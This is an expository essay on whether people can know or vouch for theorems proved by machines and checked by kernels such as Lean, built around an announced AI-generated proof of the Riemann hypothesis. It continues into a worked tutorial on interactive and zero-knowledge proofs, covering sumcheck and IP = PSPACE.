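People have begun to work out why the proof works. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* divides the argument into one hard estimate about prime numbers and two steps that mathematicians already understand well. The first step uses the estimate to show that ζ has no zeros with real part greater than 1/2. The second uses the fact that if s is one of the zeros that the hypothesis is about, then so is 1 − s. A zero with real part less than 1/2 would therefore imply another with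 real part greater than 1/2, which the first step rules out. Lean has checked both steps separately, taking the estimate as an assumption.

The estimate is the hard part. Rubinstein used three AI systems to help write a guide for human readers. The November 22 version had 265 pages and reduced the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses, none of which it proved outright.

### Why one day was enough

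Hales's referees spent years on the Kepler proof and could not certify it. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified a far longer proof in about a day, mainly because other people had written and vetted Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis before Alpöge's proof existed. The remaining work was mostly computation, which many people could do at the same time without understanding the argument or coordinating with one another.

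It also helped that Alpöge had not written the statement himself. A prover who chooses the wording can make a theorem easier to prove, by accident or on purpose, so checkers have to look for subtle changes in meaning. Here they only had to confirm that his theorem was identical to one they already trusted, which a program can do.

Axiom's proof of the classification of finite simple groups has no such advantage. Volunteers with large enough machines might check it with every kernel just as quickly. But they would also need people who know the sporadic groups well enough to read 5,600 lines of definitions and confirm that they are right, and more computers would not speed that up.

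## Is belief in an unsurveyed proof knowledge, and may one vouch for it?

When the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the Riemann hypothesis, they had strong reasons to think the theorem true, but nobody could explain the proof from end to end. Philosophers disagree about whether such reasons give mathematical knowledge, and about whether what the kernels accepted is a proof at all. This disagreement goes back to 1979, when Thomas Tymoczko argued that the four color theorem had changed what mathematicians mean by "proof".

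### Tymoczko's argument

On the traditional view, people know theorems *a priori*, that is, by reasoning alone. Once someone understands the numerals, no observation is needed to establish that 5 + 7 = 12. Knowledge that it rained last night is *a posteriori*, or empirical, because it depends on what somebody saw or heard. According to *Revisiting “The New 4CT Problem”* (2024), most opponents of the traditional view, such as John Stuart Mill and W. V. Quine, drew on general theories of knowledge and not on the study of mathematics. Tymoczko started from a particular proof. Simplifying the reconstruction by Secco and Pereira, his argument runs:

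1. A proof is convincing, surveyable and formalizable.
2. The proof of the four color theorem is convincing and formalizable, but not surveyable.
3. A computer run takes the place of the missing survey, and our confidence in computers depends on evidence about how machines and programs behave.
4. So either nobody has proved the theorem, or a proof may now include an experiment.

Mathematicians had accepted the theorem, so Tymoczko drew the second conclusion. In his view, the four color theorem was the first that people know only a posteriori, and it opened mathematics to the kinds of error that affect experiments. He stressed that nobody had seen a proof of the theorem, or even a proof that there is one. No computer had printed out the reducibility part in full, and he admitted that such a printout would be of little use to people.

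The argument depends mainly on the third premise. According to *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (Duede and Davey, 2024), Tymoczko thought we must assume that carefully written programs reliably give true results. Pure reasoning can't establish this, any more than it can establish that a telescope works. If we need the assumption to reach the theorem, our knowledge of the theorem is empirical too.

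Tymoczko had already granted that the proof of the four-color theorem could be formalized, so Gonthier's formal version does not remove his objection. People still cannot survey the proof and need a computer to check it. The same argument applies to the Riemann hypothesis.

Appel replied in 1984 that the proof was "easily replicable", since any worried reader could write a program and run the check again. That is a good reason to trust the result, but Tymoczko could have agreed, since scientists also want their experiments to be repeatable. Secco and Pereira find a better point in Appel's reply, which is that a reader who knows how computers work can survey the algorithm, even if nobody can survey everything the computer does when it runs.

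### Was anything new?

Paul Teller answered in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused a proof with our verification of it, and that surveyability concerns our access to a proof. When a good mathematician writes a proof that a student can't follow, it is still a proof in the ordinary sense. The same is true of a proof that no human can follow, by a computer that uses our own methods. We may reasonably worry that the computer has made a mistake, but that is a worry about whether the proof is correct, not about what kind of thing it is.

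If Teller is right, the first premise is false and the meaning of "proof" has not changed. But his reply doesn't settle whether belief in an unsurveyed proof is knowledge. Even if a correct proof is stored on a hard drive, nobody knows the result from it without a reason to think the proof is correct, and Tymoczko could still say that this reason is empirical.

Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker accepted that computer-assisted proof is empirical but denied that this was new. Calculation has empirical aspects whether a person or a machine does it. Someone who multiplies 4,738 by 6,293 on paper trusts that they copied the digits and read their own handwriting correctly. E. R. Swart made a similar point about proofs by cases. Such a proof reduces a theorem to a finite list of cases, shows that the list is complete, and then checks each one. The form of the argument is the same whether the list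 is short enough to go through in one's head or so long that only a computer can finish it.

The history of the theorem supports them, since people could survey Kempe's proof and still missed its error. The drawback of their reply is that if every act of copying counts as empirical evidence, hardly any proof with a long calculation gives purely a priori knowledge.

In 2008, Dag Prawitz took a position between these. He agreed with Tymoczko that people know such theorems only a posteriori, but he did not think this made the theorems any less certain. A computer's report that it has found a proof may deserve more trust than a mathematician's. This seems right, and it matters for vouching because anyone who vouches for a theorem needs to know how likely it is to be wrong. Calling the evidence empirical does not tell them that, since people can be very sure of things they know empirically, such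 as that the sun is hot.

### Relying on other people

Most mathematicians who accept the four color theorem have neither run nor read the programs used to prove it, so they are taking somebody's word for it. In 1985 the philosopher John Hardwig asked what people in this position can know. One of his examples was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment alone. Hardwig argued that if you have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons for a claim, then you have good reasons to believe it yourself, even if you could not follow the expert's reasons. He thought this meant that either people can know things without having the evidence for them, or only the community as a whole knows them.

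On this account you don't need to see the proof, but you need grounds for thinking that the expert is honest, competent and careful, and recognizes the limits of their competence. In *The Four Color Theorem*, Lipton's grounds for believing Appel and Haken are mixed. He says he has no first-hand knowledge of the proof, but he knows Appel's son, who helped with the programming and told him some of the details. He also mentions that Haken liked to say he and Appel had done only the last 20 percent of the work, and adds that someone like that deserves to be right. The son's account is some evidence that the work was careful. Haken's modesty is evidence of good character, to which Hardwig would give some weight, but a modest person can still make mistakes in discharging rules.

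Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, sets a much higher standard in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He believes results that Lean has verified but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". Descartes resolved to accept nothing until he was entirely convinced of it. By that standard, Friedman does not know that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them himself. If this were a definition of knowledge, few people would know Almgren's theorem about soap bubbles, and perhaps nobody would know the four color theorem. It is more plausible as advice about how to work, which is mainly how Friedman uses it. He thinks that mathematicians sharpen their intuitions by trying to refute them, and that they lose this benefit if they leave all the checking to a program.

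De Toffoli and Duede explain what is special about an ordinary proof without denying that people can learn from experts. Mathematicians often trust one another, but any of them could, in principle, go through an ordinary proof alone instead. No one can do this with an unsurveyable proof. A skeptic can still run a kernel on it, but is then trusting a program instead of a colleague.

### Relying on a computer

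Tyler Burge argued in 1998 that trusting a program need not make our knowledge empirical, and he used memory as his model. Suppose that halfway through a long proof you need a lemma that you remember proving this morning. You carry on from the lemma without first arguing that your memory is reliable, that you seem to remember a proof, and that the lemma is therefore probably true. If mathematicians had to argue like this, their papers would be full of claims about their memories. Burge concluded that people have a right to rely on memory unless they have a reason not to, and that they can still know a priori what they prove with its help.

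He thought the same of a computer that does our own reasoning for us. Appel and Haken inferred the theorem from the reasoning the computer had carried out, without using the reliability of computers as a premise. They had to test the program first, but on Burge's account the tests only established that the machine could do this reasoning. The tests are no more part of the proof than an eye test is part of a proof that somebody reads. Appel and Haken would have lost their right to rely on the machine if they had found out that it was faulty, but they did not have to show in advance that it was working.

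Burge did not extend this to every source that is usually right. A thermometer is reliable, but someone who trusts it relies on more than reasoning. He also considered a mathematical genius whose explanations are so obscure that nobody understands them. If the genius has always been right, we have a good inductive reason to believe the next result, but the genius is not doing our reasoning for us in a way we understand.

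Duede and Davey think that modern AI is in the same position as the genius. They call a program transparent if people know what procedure it follows and can see how the code carries it out. Appel and Haken could have said at any moment which case their program was working on and what it was doing with it. (Duede and Davey say the program four-colored 1,834 graphs. It actually tested configurations for reducibility, but this doesn't affect their argument.) People understand how to train a neural network, but they can look up every number inside a trained one and still be unable to say what procedure it follows. Suppose a network had sorted thousands of graphs into those that need a fifth color and those that don't, without a mistake. Its verdict on a new graph would be strong evidence, but Duede and Davey would not count a belief based on it as a priori knowledge.

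They see two ways around this. One is to check what the AI produces. In 2023 researchers used a language model to look for large *cap sets*. In the case they improved, each point is a list of eight digits, each 0, 1 or 2, and no three different points may add up, digit by digit, to multiples of 3. The model wrote program after program for generating such sets, and the researchers fed the best programs back to it, until one produced a set of 512 points, beating the previous record of 496. Any two points determine the third that would break the rule, so we can check the set by confirming that this third point is missing for each of the 130,816 pairs. Duede and Davey say that a mathematician can easily do this. Most would want a short program to help, but none would need to know how the model came up with the set.

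The other way is for the AI to write a formal proof and for people to run a transparent checker on it. In principle, we could say at any moment which step the checker has reached and which rule it is applying. We then learn the result from the checker, so it doesn't matter that nobody knows how the AI found the proof or that nobody could survey it. Duede and Davey published this argument more than two years before Alpöge's announcement, and it closely fits the Riemann hypothesis case.

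Their account leaves open who has to understand the checker. Probably few of the people who ran nanoda on the Riemann hypothesis could explain how it treats nested definitions, and the experts who maintain Lean's official kernel had missed a serious flaw in that part of it. A number theorist who relies on a kernel is usually relying on the people who understand it, so Hardwig's conditions apply after all. The number theorist needs some reason to think these people are competent and would report any problem they found.

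### What Burge took back

Burge also used to think that people can know a theorem a priori because someone told them. He pointed out that most of us first knew the Pythagorean theorem this way. *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori* (Graham 2018) reports that by 2011 Burge had given this up and thought that our grounds for believing what others tell us are always partly empirical. Begby's *Cognition through Understanding*, a review of Burge's collected essays, explains that the fact that somebody asserted the theorem is part of what supports our belief in it, and we can discover that fact only by hearing or reading something. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*, he had been misled by cases in which a listener mishears the words and still has good grounds for the belief. He had taken these to show that hearing contributes nothing to the grounds, but later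 decided that the grounds survive only because hearing is so reliable in general.

This appears to affect computers too, since someone has to read on a screen that a kernel accepted the proof. Graham explains that, for Burge, one empirical element makes the grounds as a whole empirical. Duede and Davey rely on the 1998 argument, so they may have to give up the claim that the knowledge is a priori. They would lose less than it seems, because Burge still thinks that people can learn from a source without first establishing that it is reliable, as long as they understand the claim and have no stronger reason to doubt it. Begby thinks that once a belief has both a priori and empirical support, it is futile to ask whether it is really a priori.

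The condition about doubt became important in July 2026, when Kumar's false disproof of the Collatz conjecture gave everyone a reason to doubt Lean's kernel, at least when a proof's author might be looking for flaws in the kernel. After that, the absence of a particular reason for suspicion was no longer enough. People needed evidence that nothing similar had happened in the proof they were considering, and they got it by checking the proof with other kernels and looking for strange constructions in it.

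Burge's distinction between two kinds of support also helps to separate knowing from vouching. An *entitlement* is a right to believe something without having reasons for it. If we have reasons, we have a *justification*. A child who believes the Pythagorean theorem because a teacher said so has an entitlement, and may well know the theorem, but can tell a skeptic only that the teacher said so. Someone who vouches for a theorem is answerable for it, and a person who can't give reasons has little to answer with. So someone may know that a theorem is true without being in a position to vouch for it.

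### The case against bare truth

If this is right, many people knew within days of Alpöge's announcement that the Riemann hypothesis was true. Many mathematicians would say that knowing this was never the main thing they wanted.

In 1999 Yehuda Rav imagined an *oracle*, a source of answers that people can question but not look inside. As Enayat (2026) retells it in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*, a mathematician types a problem into a machine called PYTHIAGORA and at once receives the answer "true" or "false". Logicians have shown that no such machine is possible, but Rav asked what would happen if one existed. If proofs served only to establish truth, mathematicians could stop proving things and spend their time on conjectures. Rav thought this would end mathematics, because people develop new methods and concepts while looking for proofs. This would explain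 why mathematicians keep looking for new proofs of theorems that nobody doubts. A second proof may introduce a technique that works elsewhere or show that an assumption was unnecessary.

Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis put forward a more social version of this view in 1979, when they argued against the formal verification of programs. They wrote that a proof is a message, and that people come to believe a theorem after others have read, criticized, generalized and used the proof. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) applies this view to OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts, which it calls industrial pollution. DeMillo and Lipton think a machine-checked proof that nobody can read transmits a single bit, verified or not verified, and does not function as a proof. They have three objections to such proofs.

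Euler's formula, V − E + F = 2, was originally about solids with flat faces. Euler assumed that a solid has no holes or cavities. A cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its middle has 16 vertices, 24 edges and 12 faces, which gives 4. Mathematicians needed about another century of argument and counterexamples to define precisely which solids obey the formula. DeMillo and Lipton doubt that anyone will refine definitions this way for proofs that nobody reads. A proof assistant might have exposed Euler's problem sooner, because nobody could have proved the formula for all solids, but it would not have shown which definition to use instead.

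DeMillo and Lipton object that anyone who accepts a Lean proof also has to trust the AI that wrote it, the compiler and the kernel. They overstate this, because the kernel checks the proof so that no one has to trust its author. They also blame the checker nanoda's failure on blind spots it shared with Lean, but nanoda had an unrelated flaw of its own. They are more convincing when they warn that a contradiction in a library everyone uses would cast doubt on every later proof that relied on it.

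Their third objection is that an unreadable proof is useless. They consider a manuscript effectively useless if a graduate student can't get a new idea out of it. They also think mathematicians gain little from knowing that a conjecture is true, since a theorem of the form "if the conjecture holds, then …" is valid either way. But the Riemann hypothesis soon had a use, since it gave people an unconditional proof of Robin's inequality. They did not get a method they could try on other problems, and that is the loss Rav, DeMillo and Lipton care about.

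Weatherall and Wolfson defend a more careful version of this view. They argue that formal correctness is neither sufficient nor necessary for a proof to be valuable. It is not sufficient because a correct proof may establish something trivial or unconnected to the rest of mathematics, or may be impossible for anyone to understand. It is not necessary, they argue, because no single formal system can set the standard. Gerhard Gentzen proved that ordinary arithmetic is consistent by a method that goes beyond ordinary arithmetic, and logicians value his proof anyway. They also argue that mistaken proofs can be valuable. Kempe's is a good example, since later proofs of the four color theorem still use his chains. None of this implies that people who rely on a kernel fail to know the theorem. Weatherall and Wolfson say they deliberately don't focus on justification, and their argument is about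 what else mathematicians want from a proof.

De Toffoli and Duede go further. They write that proofs have had to be intelligible and shareable to justify mathematical beliefs, and the AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is neither. Duede and Davey had argued that people can know a theorem from a checked proof that no one could survey, so Duede now seems to be on both sides. The two positions are compatible if people can know that a theorem is true without having what De Toffoli and Duede call a proof. But then an unintelligible proof can justify a belief, and people need an intelligible one only to hold the belief without trusting another person or a program. The Lean and Mathlib communities called the AI's proof correct but never said that anyone understood it, so on this reading De Toffoli and Duede disagree with them mainly over the word "proof".

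### Understanding after certification

The usual reply to all these critics is that understanding can come later. Yu and Jia (2025), in *Truth Without Comprehension*, attribute an optimistic version to people they call accelerationists, who point out that Newton's calculus came more than a century before anyone made it rigorous. The comparison is not close. Newton's successors had methods they could use and teach but lacked rigor, whereas in the Riemann hypothesis case people had the rigor first and had no methods to teach.

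The prime number theorem and the four color theorem are better precedents. The prime number theorem, which gives the approximate number of primes below a given number, had been proved for half a century when Paul Erdős and Atle Selberg found an elementary proof. The first proof of the four color theorem was the hardest to follow, and Robertson's team later proved it with far fewer discharging rules. The same thing has begun to happen with proofs by AI. *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a result that AI did much to discover and that mathematicians then checked, digested and presented to others.

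This may not always work. Yu and Jia point to results in logic showing that some true statements have no substantially shorter proof within a given system, and they think AI may be producing proofs of this kind. The Riemann hypothesis has been an encouraging case so far, since Sernau's version of the proof is more than 200 times shorter than Alpöge's. But a shorter proof is not necessarily one that people understand, and Claude did part of the shortening.

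Another difficulty is that people may stop trying to understand proofs. DeMillo and Lipton report the mathematician Terence Tao's warning that undigested machine solutions discourage people from looking for more insightful ones. Enayat expects certified proofs to become abundant while understanding falls far behind. But certification also makes trying to understand a proof less risky, because a mathematician who spends three years on a certified proof is very unlikely to find at the end that the theorem is false, an assurance that readers of Kempe's proof did not have.

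### Vouching for the check, the theorem and the explanation

A person asked about the Riemann hypothesis might vouch for any of three things, each of which needs different grounds: that somebody carried out the check, that the hypothesis is true, or that they understand why it is true.

To vouch for the check, you must have run it yourself or have a good record of how someone else did. Sutherland could do this, because he had run much of it himself and kept a public record. None of this takes any knowledge of number theory. It is also easy to pass on, because anyone with a large enough machine can repeat the run. (A test that depends on the checker's secret random choices is harder to pass on, since other people have to believe that the choices really were secret.)

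Vouching for the theorem also requires that the kernels be sound enough for the purpose, that the axioms be consistent, and that the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Hardly anyone is an expert on all three. A number theorist may be sure of the statement but have to take the kernel on trust, while the reverse may be true of a Lean developer. Under Hardwig's argument, they can still vouch for the theorem together, as the communities did, if each has good reasons to trust the others and they make clear what the assurance rests on.

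Kernels and testimony give no grounds for claiming to understand why the theorem holds. You can learn from someone else that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but you can't understand why it is true just by being assured that another person does. Understanding it requires being able to explain the argument, answer questions about it and say what would go wrong if an assumption changed. Alpöge admitted that he could not yet do this for large parts of his own proof, but he could still vouch for the theorem because he had the same grounds for doing so as everybody else.

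Understanding an argument also does not guarantee that it is correct. Hales understood his proof of the Kepler conjecture better than almost anyone, but he still left a gap in it. A mathematician who can explain a long proof is well placed to vouch for its ideas, but may have to rely on a kernel, which checks the proof without any understanding of those ideas, to establish that the theorem is true.

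## How can a weak verifier catch a powerful prover by asking random questions?

A kernel can check a formal proof only after somebody has written it out in full, and a longer proof takes longer to check. In the multiplication test with a secret prime, the verifier can do much less work than the prover. In the 1980s computer scientists began to ask what else a verifier could test by making random choices, and they found that it could test some claims for which nobody knew a written proof of manageable length.

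### A proof as a conversation

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, distinguish proofs one can write down in a book from proofs one can explain in class. A writer has to answer every possible question in advance, while a lecturer only has to answer the ones students ask. In their *interactive proofs*, a prover with unlimited computing power exchanges messages with a verifier that must work in *polynomial time*, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the claim's length, such as the square or cube. The verifier may toss coins to decide what to ask.

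Completeness and soundness then become statements about probability, usually in this form:

- *Completeness*: if the claim is true, an honest prover gets the verifier to accept with probability at least 2/3.
- *Soundness*: if the claim is false, no prover gets the verifier to accept with probability above 1/3, whatever strategy it follows.

A one-in-three chance of error is too high in practice, but the verifier can repeat the conversation many times and go with the majority result, which quickly makes both kinds of error very unlikely. In many protocols an honest prover always succeeds, so only soundness involves any risk of error. Goldwasser and colleagues stress that the verifier need not trust the prover or even know who it is. The verifier has to trust only that its own coin tosses are random.

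The verifier's random coin tosses are essential. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson point out in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* that a verifier without them would gain nothing from the conversation. The prover could work out all the verifier's questions in advance, write them down with their answers, and hand over an ordinary written proof.

László Babai independently proposed a similar system in 1985, calling the prover Merlin and the verifier Arthur. Merlin sees Arthur's coins as soon as they land, while the verifier in the other system can keep its coins secret. Goldwasser and Michael Sipser later proved that both systems can establish exactly the same claims, even though secrecy looks like a great advantage. In both systems, the prover does not know how a coin will land before the verifier tosses it.

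### Telling two graphs apart

Two graphs are *isomorphic* if they differ only in the labels on their vertices. This is easy to prove to someone by listing which vertex of one corresponds to which vertex of the other, since anyone can then check that the edges match. It is harder to prove that two graphs are not isomorphic. With 30 vertices there are more than 10³² ways to match them up, and in the mid-1980s nobody knew a short written proof that would work for every such pair. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson found an interactive one:

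1. The verifier tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs, relabels its vertices in a random order, and sends the result to the prover. It keeps the coin secret.
2. The prover says which of the two graphs the verifier started from.
3. The verifier rejects the claim if the prover is wrong, and otherwise starts another round.

Suppose one graph is a path, with four vertices in a row, and the other is a star, with one vertex joined to three others. However the verifier shuffles the labels, the star still has a vertex with three neighbors and the path does not, so the prover always gives the right answer. Large graphs may have no such obvious difference, but a prover with unlimited computing power can try every possible matching of the vertices.

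Now suppose the prover is lying and the graphs are isomorphic. Any relabeled copy of the first graph is then also a relabeled copy of the second, and a random shuffle is equally likely to produce it from either. The graph the prover receives therefore contains no information about the coin flip, so the prover can only guess, however much computing power it has. A lying prover passes each round with probability 1/2, and all 20 rounds with probability 1/2²⁰, about one in a million.

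People can use the same method to test a friend who claims to be able to tell two wines apart. They pour from one of the bottles out of the friend's sight and ask which it was. They don't need to be able to taste the difference themselves, but the friend must not be able to see the bottles.

### Sumcheck

Many hard problems come down to adding up an enormous number of terms. In December 1989 Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan found a way for a prover to convince a verifier of such a total. The version that people now usually teach is called *sumcheck*. Take the polynomial

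g(x, y) = x + 2xy + 3y

and the claim that its values add up to 10 when x and y are each either 0 or 1. The four values are 0, 3, 1 and 6, so this is easy to confirm by hand. But each extra variable doubles the number of terms, and with 100 variables nobody could add them all up. In sumcheck the verifier never does so. It works out the value of g only once, at a random point.

Both parties do all their arithmetic *modulo 101*, which means that they keep only the remainder after dividing by 101. This keeps the numbers small and gives the verifier a fixed pool of 101 numbers to draw from. For a true claim, the protocol runs as follows:

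1. The prover claims that the total is 10. It leaves the first variable open as X, adds up over the second, and sends the result: g(X, 0) + g(X, 1) = X + (3X + 3) = 4X + 3.
2. The verifier puts in X = 0 and X = 1 and adds the results: 3 + 7 = 10, as claimed. It then draws a random challenge, say 5, and sends it to the prover. Since 4 × 5 + 3 = 23, the prover is now committed to the claim that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 23.
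3. The prover sends g(5, X) = 13X + 5.
4. The verifier checks that 5 + 18 = 23 and draws a second challenge, say 7. The prover is now committed to g(5, 7) = 13 × 7 + 5 = 96.
5. The verifier works out g(5, 7) for itself. It is 5 + 70 + 21 = 96, so the verifier accepts.

Suppose the prover instead claims that the total is 11. It can't send the correct polynomial, 4X + 3, because the verifier would see that its values at 0 and 1 add up to 10. It might send 5X + 3, whose values are 3 and 8, and pass the first check. But 5X + 3 and 4X + 3 agree only where X is 0. If the challenge is 0, the prover escapes detection and can answer truthfully from then on. If the challenge is 5, the prover has committed to 28, but the true value is 23, so it has to lie again. It might now send 18X + 5 in place of 13X + 5, since 5 + 23 = 28. If the second challenge is 7, the prover has committed to 131, which is 30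 modulo 101, and the verifier finds that g(5, 7) is 96.

The prover could send a different false polynomial and go undetected at some other challenge, but in each round it can go undetected at no more than one of the 101 possible challenges. Over two rounds, a cheating prover therefore succeeds with probability at most 2/101, or about 2 percent.

The same reasoning gives a general bound. Suppose g has v variables, its degree in each is at most d, and the arithmetic is modulo a prime p. (Mathematicians call the numbers modulo p a *field* of size p.) If the prover's current claim is false, the correct polynomial would fail the verifier's addition, so the prover has to send a different one. Two different polynomials of degree at most d agree in at most d places, because their difference also has degree at most d and so has at most d zeros. At most d of the p challenges can therefore turn the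 false claim into a true one. The prover gets v chances at this, so its probability of success is at most

vd/p.

If the prover is never lucky, its last claim is false, and the verifier detects this by calculating g. The verifier can make the bound as small as needed by using a larger prime. This adds little work, because doubling the number of digits in p roughly squares p.

### Turning logic into polynomials

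Most claims are not about sums of polynomials, but a method called *arithmetization* can turn a great many of them into such sums. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. Then "not a" becomes 1 − a, and "a and b" becomes ab, which is 1 only if both are 1. "a or b" means that a and b are not both false, so it becomes 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), or a + b − ab. For example, the formula "x or y, and not z" becomes

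(x + y − xy)(1 − z).

This is 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false. Adding up its values for all eight combinations of x, y and z gives 3, the number of combinations that make the formula true. A prover can use sumcheck to convince a verifier of this count for any formula, however many combinations there are.

This includes showing that the number is zero. *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* (Lund, Fortnow and colleagues, 1992) gives the example of coloring a graph with three colors. A prover can show that this is possible by exhibiting a coloring, but nobody knew a short proof that worked in general for showing that it is impossible. With arithmetization, the prover writes a formula that is true for exactly the correct three-colorings and uses sumcheck to show that their number is zero. If the formula has 100 variables and 1,000 symbols, the degree is at most 1,000.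 The prime has to be larger than 2¹⁰⁰, so that a positive number of colorings can't leave remainder zero. The bound vd/p is then less than one in 10²⁵.

The original protocol of December 1989 dealt with the *permanent* of a table of zeros and ones rather than with formulas. The permanent counts, for instance, the ways to pair off N boys with N girls if only some of the pairs are acceptable. Lund and colleagues credit the version with formulas to Babai and Fortnow and to Adi Shamir. The result surprised experts, including Babai, who recalls in *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction* that he had thought interactive proofs were probably too weak for this, partly because they were known to fail when the computation can consult certain oracles.

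### IP = PSPACE

The four announced their protocol by e-mail on December 13, 1989, and others immediately tried to extend it. Babai thinks there may have been more than a dozen competitors. Shamir was the first to succeed, announcing his result on December 26 in a message with the subject line "IP=PSPACE".

IP is the class of problems with interactive proofs. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One problem in PSPACE is determining which player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex. A written proof of the answer might have to give a reply to every possible line of play, and there are far too many to list. Shamir (1992), in *IP = PSPACE*, proved that the two classes are the same, so a powerful prover can convince a verifier of the answer in a conversation of manageable length.

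Computer scientists already knew one half of this. A computer can go through every possible conversation in an interactive proof one at a time, reusing the same memory, and work out the best chance any prover would have of convincing the verifier. For the other half, Shamir needed a protocol for formulas of the form "for every x there is a y such that for every z …", since every problem in PSPACE reduces to one of these. They resemble games in which I have a reply to every move my opponent makes.

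Shamir arithmetized "there is a y" by adding the polynomial's values at y = 0 and y = 1, and "for every y" by multiplying them. The result is zero if the formula is false and positive if it is true. But multiplying can double the degree. For example, "x equals y" becomes xy + (1 − x)(1 − y), which has degree one in x. For "for every y, x equals y", we multiply the polynomial's value at y = 0, which is 1 − x, by its value at y = 1, which is x. This gives x(1 − x), which has degree two. After thirty doublings the degree could be over a billion, and the verifier would not have time to read the prover's messages.

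Shamir solved this by renaming variables. After each "for every", he replaced all the earlier variables with fresh copies and added the condition that each copy equals its original. Each variable goes through at most two of the multiplications, so the degrees stay low, while the formula grows to at most about the square of its original length. The final value can still be far too large to write down, so the prover first names a prime that does not divide it, and both parties work modulo that prime. If the formula is false, the value is zero, which every prime divides, so a cheating prover cannot name a prime that meets the requirement.

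### A prover that could exist

Merlin needs his unlimited computing power because, with 100 variables, even an honest prover in sumcheck may have to add up about 2⁹⁹ terms to write its first message. No real machine could do this, so for many years these protocols were mainly of theoretical interest.

Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum changed this in 2008 with a paper on interactive proofs for "muggles", the Harry Potter books' word for people without magic. *Doubly Efficient Proof Systems* (Jin, 2024) explains that their system is called doubly efficient because its prover runs in polynomial time and its verifier needs only slightly more time than it takes to read the input. A person with a weak computer could therefore delegate a long calculation to a company with a strong one and check the answer without repeating the work.

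The protocol treats the calculation as a circuit, with layers of additions and multiplications that each take their inputs from the layer below. The prover first states the output. The two parties represent the values in each layer by a polynomial, so that a claim about one layer becomes a claim about a sum over the layer below. Sumcheck reduces this to two claims about the lower layer's polynomial, each giving its value at one point. To combine them, the verifier draws a line through the two points, asks the prover for the polynomial's values along it, and picks a random point on the line. The prover's value at that point becomes the new claim, which is almost certainly false if either of the two claims was false. Lund and his colleagues had used the same method to combine two claims about permanents.

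The parties continue layer by layer until they reach the input, which the verifier already has. The verifier's work depends mainly on the length of the input and the number of layers, and hardly on how many operations each layer contains. The verifier therefore saves the most work on calculations that many processors could do in parallel. When each step has to wait for the one before, there are as many layers as steps, so the verifier saves little.

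According to *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026), people already widely use a related family of very short proofs for delegated computation. Many of these build on proofs that a verifier can check by reading only a few symbols. The short proofs have weaker soundness because they protect the verifier only against provers that lack the computing power to break certain codes, so a prover like Merlin could fool the verifier, though a real company presumably could not.

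Interactive proofs can also check programs that nobody has read. Babai explains that if a program is supposed to compute permanents, we can treat it as the prover and question it about its own answer. If the program passes, that answer is almost certainly right, and if it fails, it must be wrong about some permanent. The test works only for calculations with a suitable algebraic structure, so the referees of the Kepler proof could not use it.

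### Conviction without insight

A prover may want to convince a verifier of a claim while giving away as little as possible. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff called a proof *zero-knowledge* if the verifier learns nothing from it except that the claim is true. They made this precise by asking whether the verifier could have produced the conversation alone. They compared the verifier to a reporter deciding whether to phone a police officer about a crime. If the reporter could write down the same conversation at home without calling, the call would be a waste of time.

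Goldreich and colleagues proved that such proofs exist for a huge range of claims, and map coloring is again the example. Suppose the prover knows a way to color a graph with three colors so that no edge joins two vertices of the same color. It first swaps the colors at random, perhaps turning every red vertex blue, every blue one green and every green one red. It then locks the color of each vertex in a separate box. The verifier picks an edge, and the prover opens the boxes at its two ends. If the colors are the same, the verifier rejects the claim. Otherwise the prover swaps the colors again, fills new boxes, and they repeat the test.

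If the graph has no correct three-coloring, then every time the prover fills the boxes, at least one edge must have the same color at both ends. With 100 edges, the verifier finds a bad one with probability at least 1/100 in each round, so a cheating prover's chance of passing 1,400 rounds is below one in a million. If the coloring is correct, the verifier sees only two different colors chosen at random, which it could have chosen itself. It can't combine what it sees in different rounds, because the prover swaps the colors each time. In practice the prover uses encryption instead of boxes, so the guarantee depends on the encryption being secure.

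The graph test from earlier is zero-knowledge only if the verifier follows the rules. An honest verifier knows which graph it shuffled, so it learns nothing from the prover's answer. But a dishonest one could send a third graph and learn which of the original two it matches. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson prevented this by making the verifier first show that it knows which of the two its graph matches.

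A kernel can quickly check a formal proof once somebody supplies it, and any claim that can be checked this way can be turned into a claim that some graph has a three-coloring. *How to Prove a Theorem So No One Else Can Claim It* (Blum 1986) describes how a person could use a zero-knowledge proof to give highly convincing evidence that a theorem is true and that they know an ordinary proof of it, without revealing anything about that proof. So in principle, Alpöge could have convinced a skeptic that he had a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis without showing any of it.

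A zero-knowledge proof is a more extreme case than any of the unsurveyable proofs, because it transmits only a single bit: whether the theorem is true. The verifier can reach any desired level of confidence in the theorem, but has no reasoning to study afterwards. DeMillo and Lipton make the single-bit complaint about machine-checked proofs that nobody can read, but the reasoning in those proofs is still in the file, and within days people had begun to extract a structure from Alpöge's proof.

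### Can the verifier convince anyone else?

After twenty rounds of the graph test, a verifier knows its chance of error, but it is less clear whether it can pass its confidence in the result on to others. Philosophers have mostly discussed this problem using a simpler random test that needs no prover.

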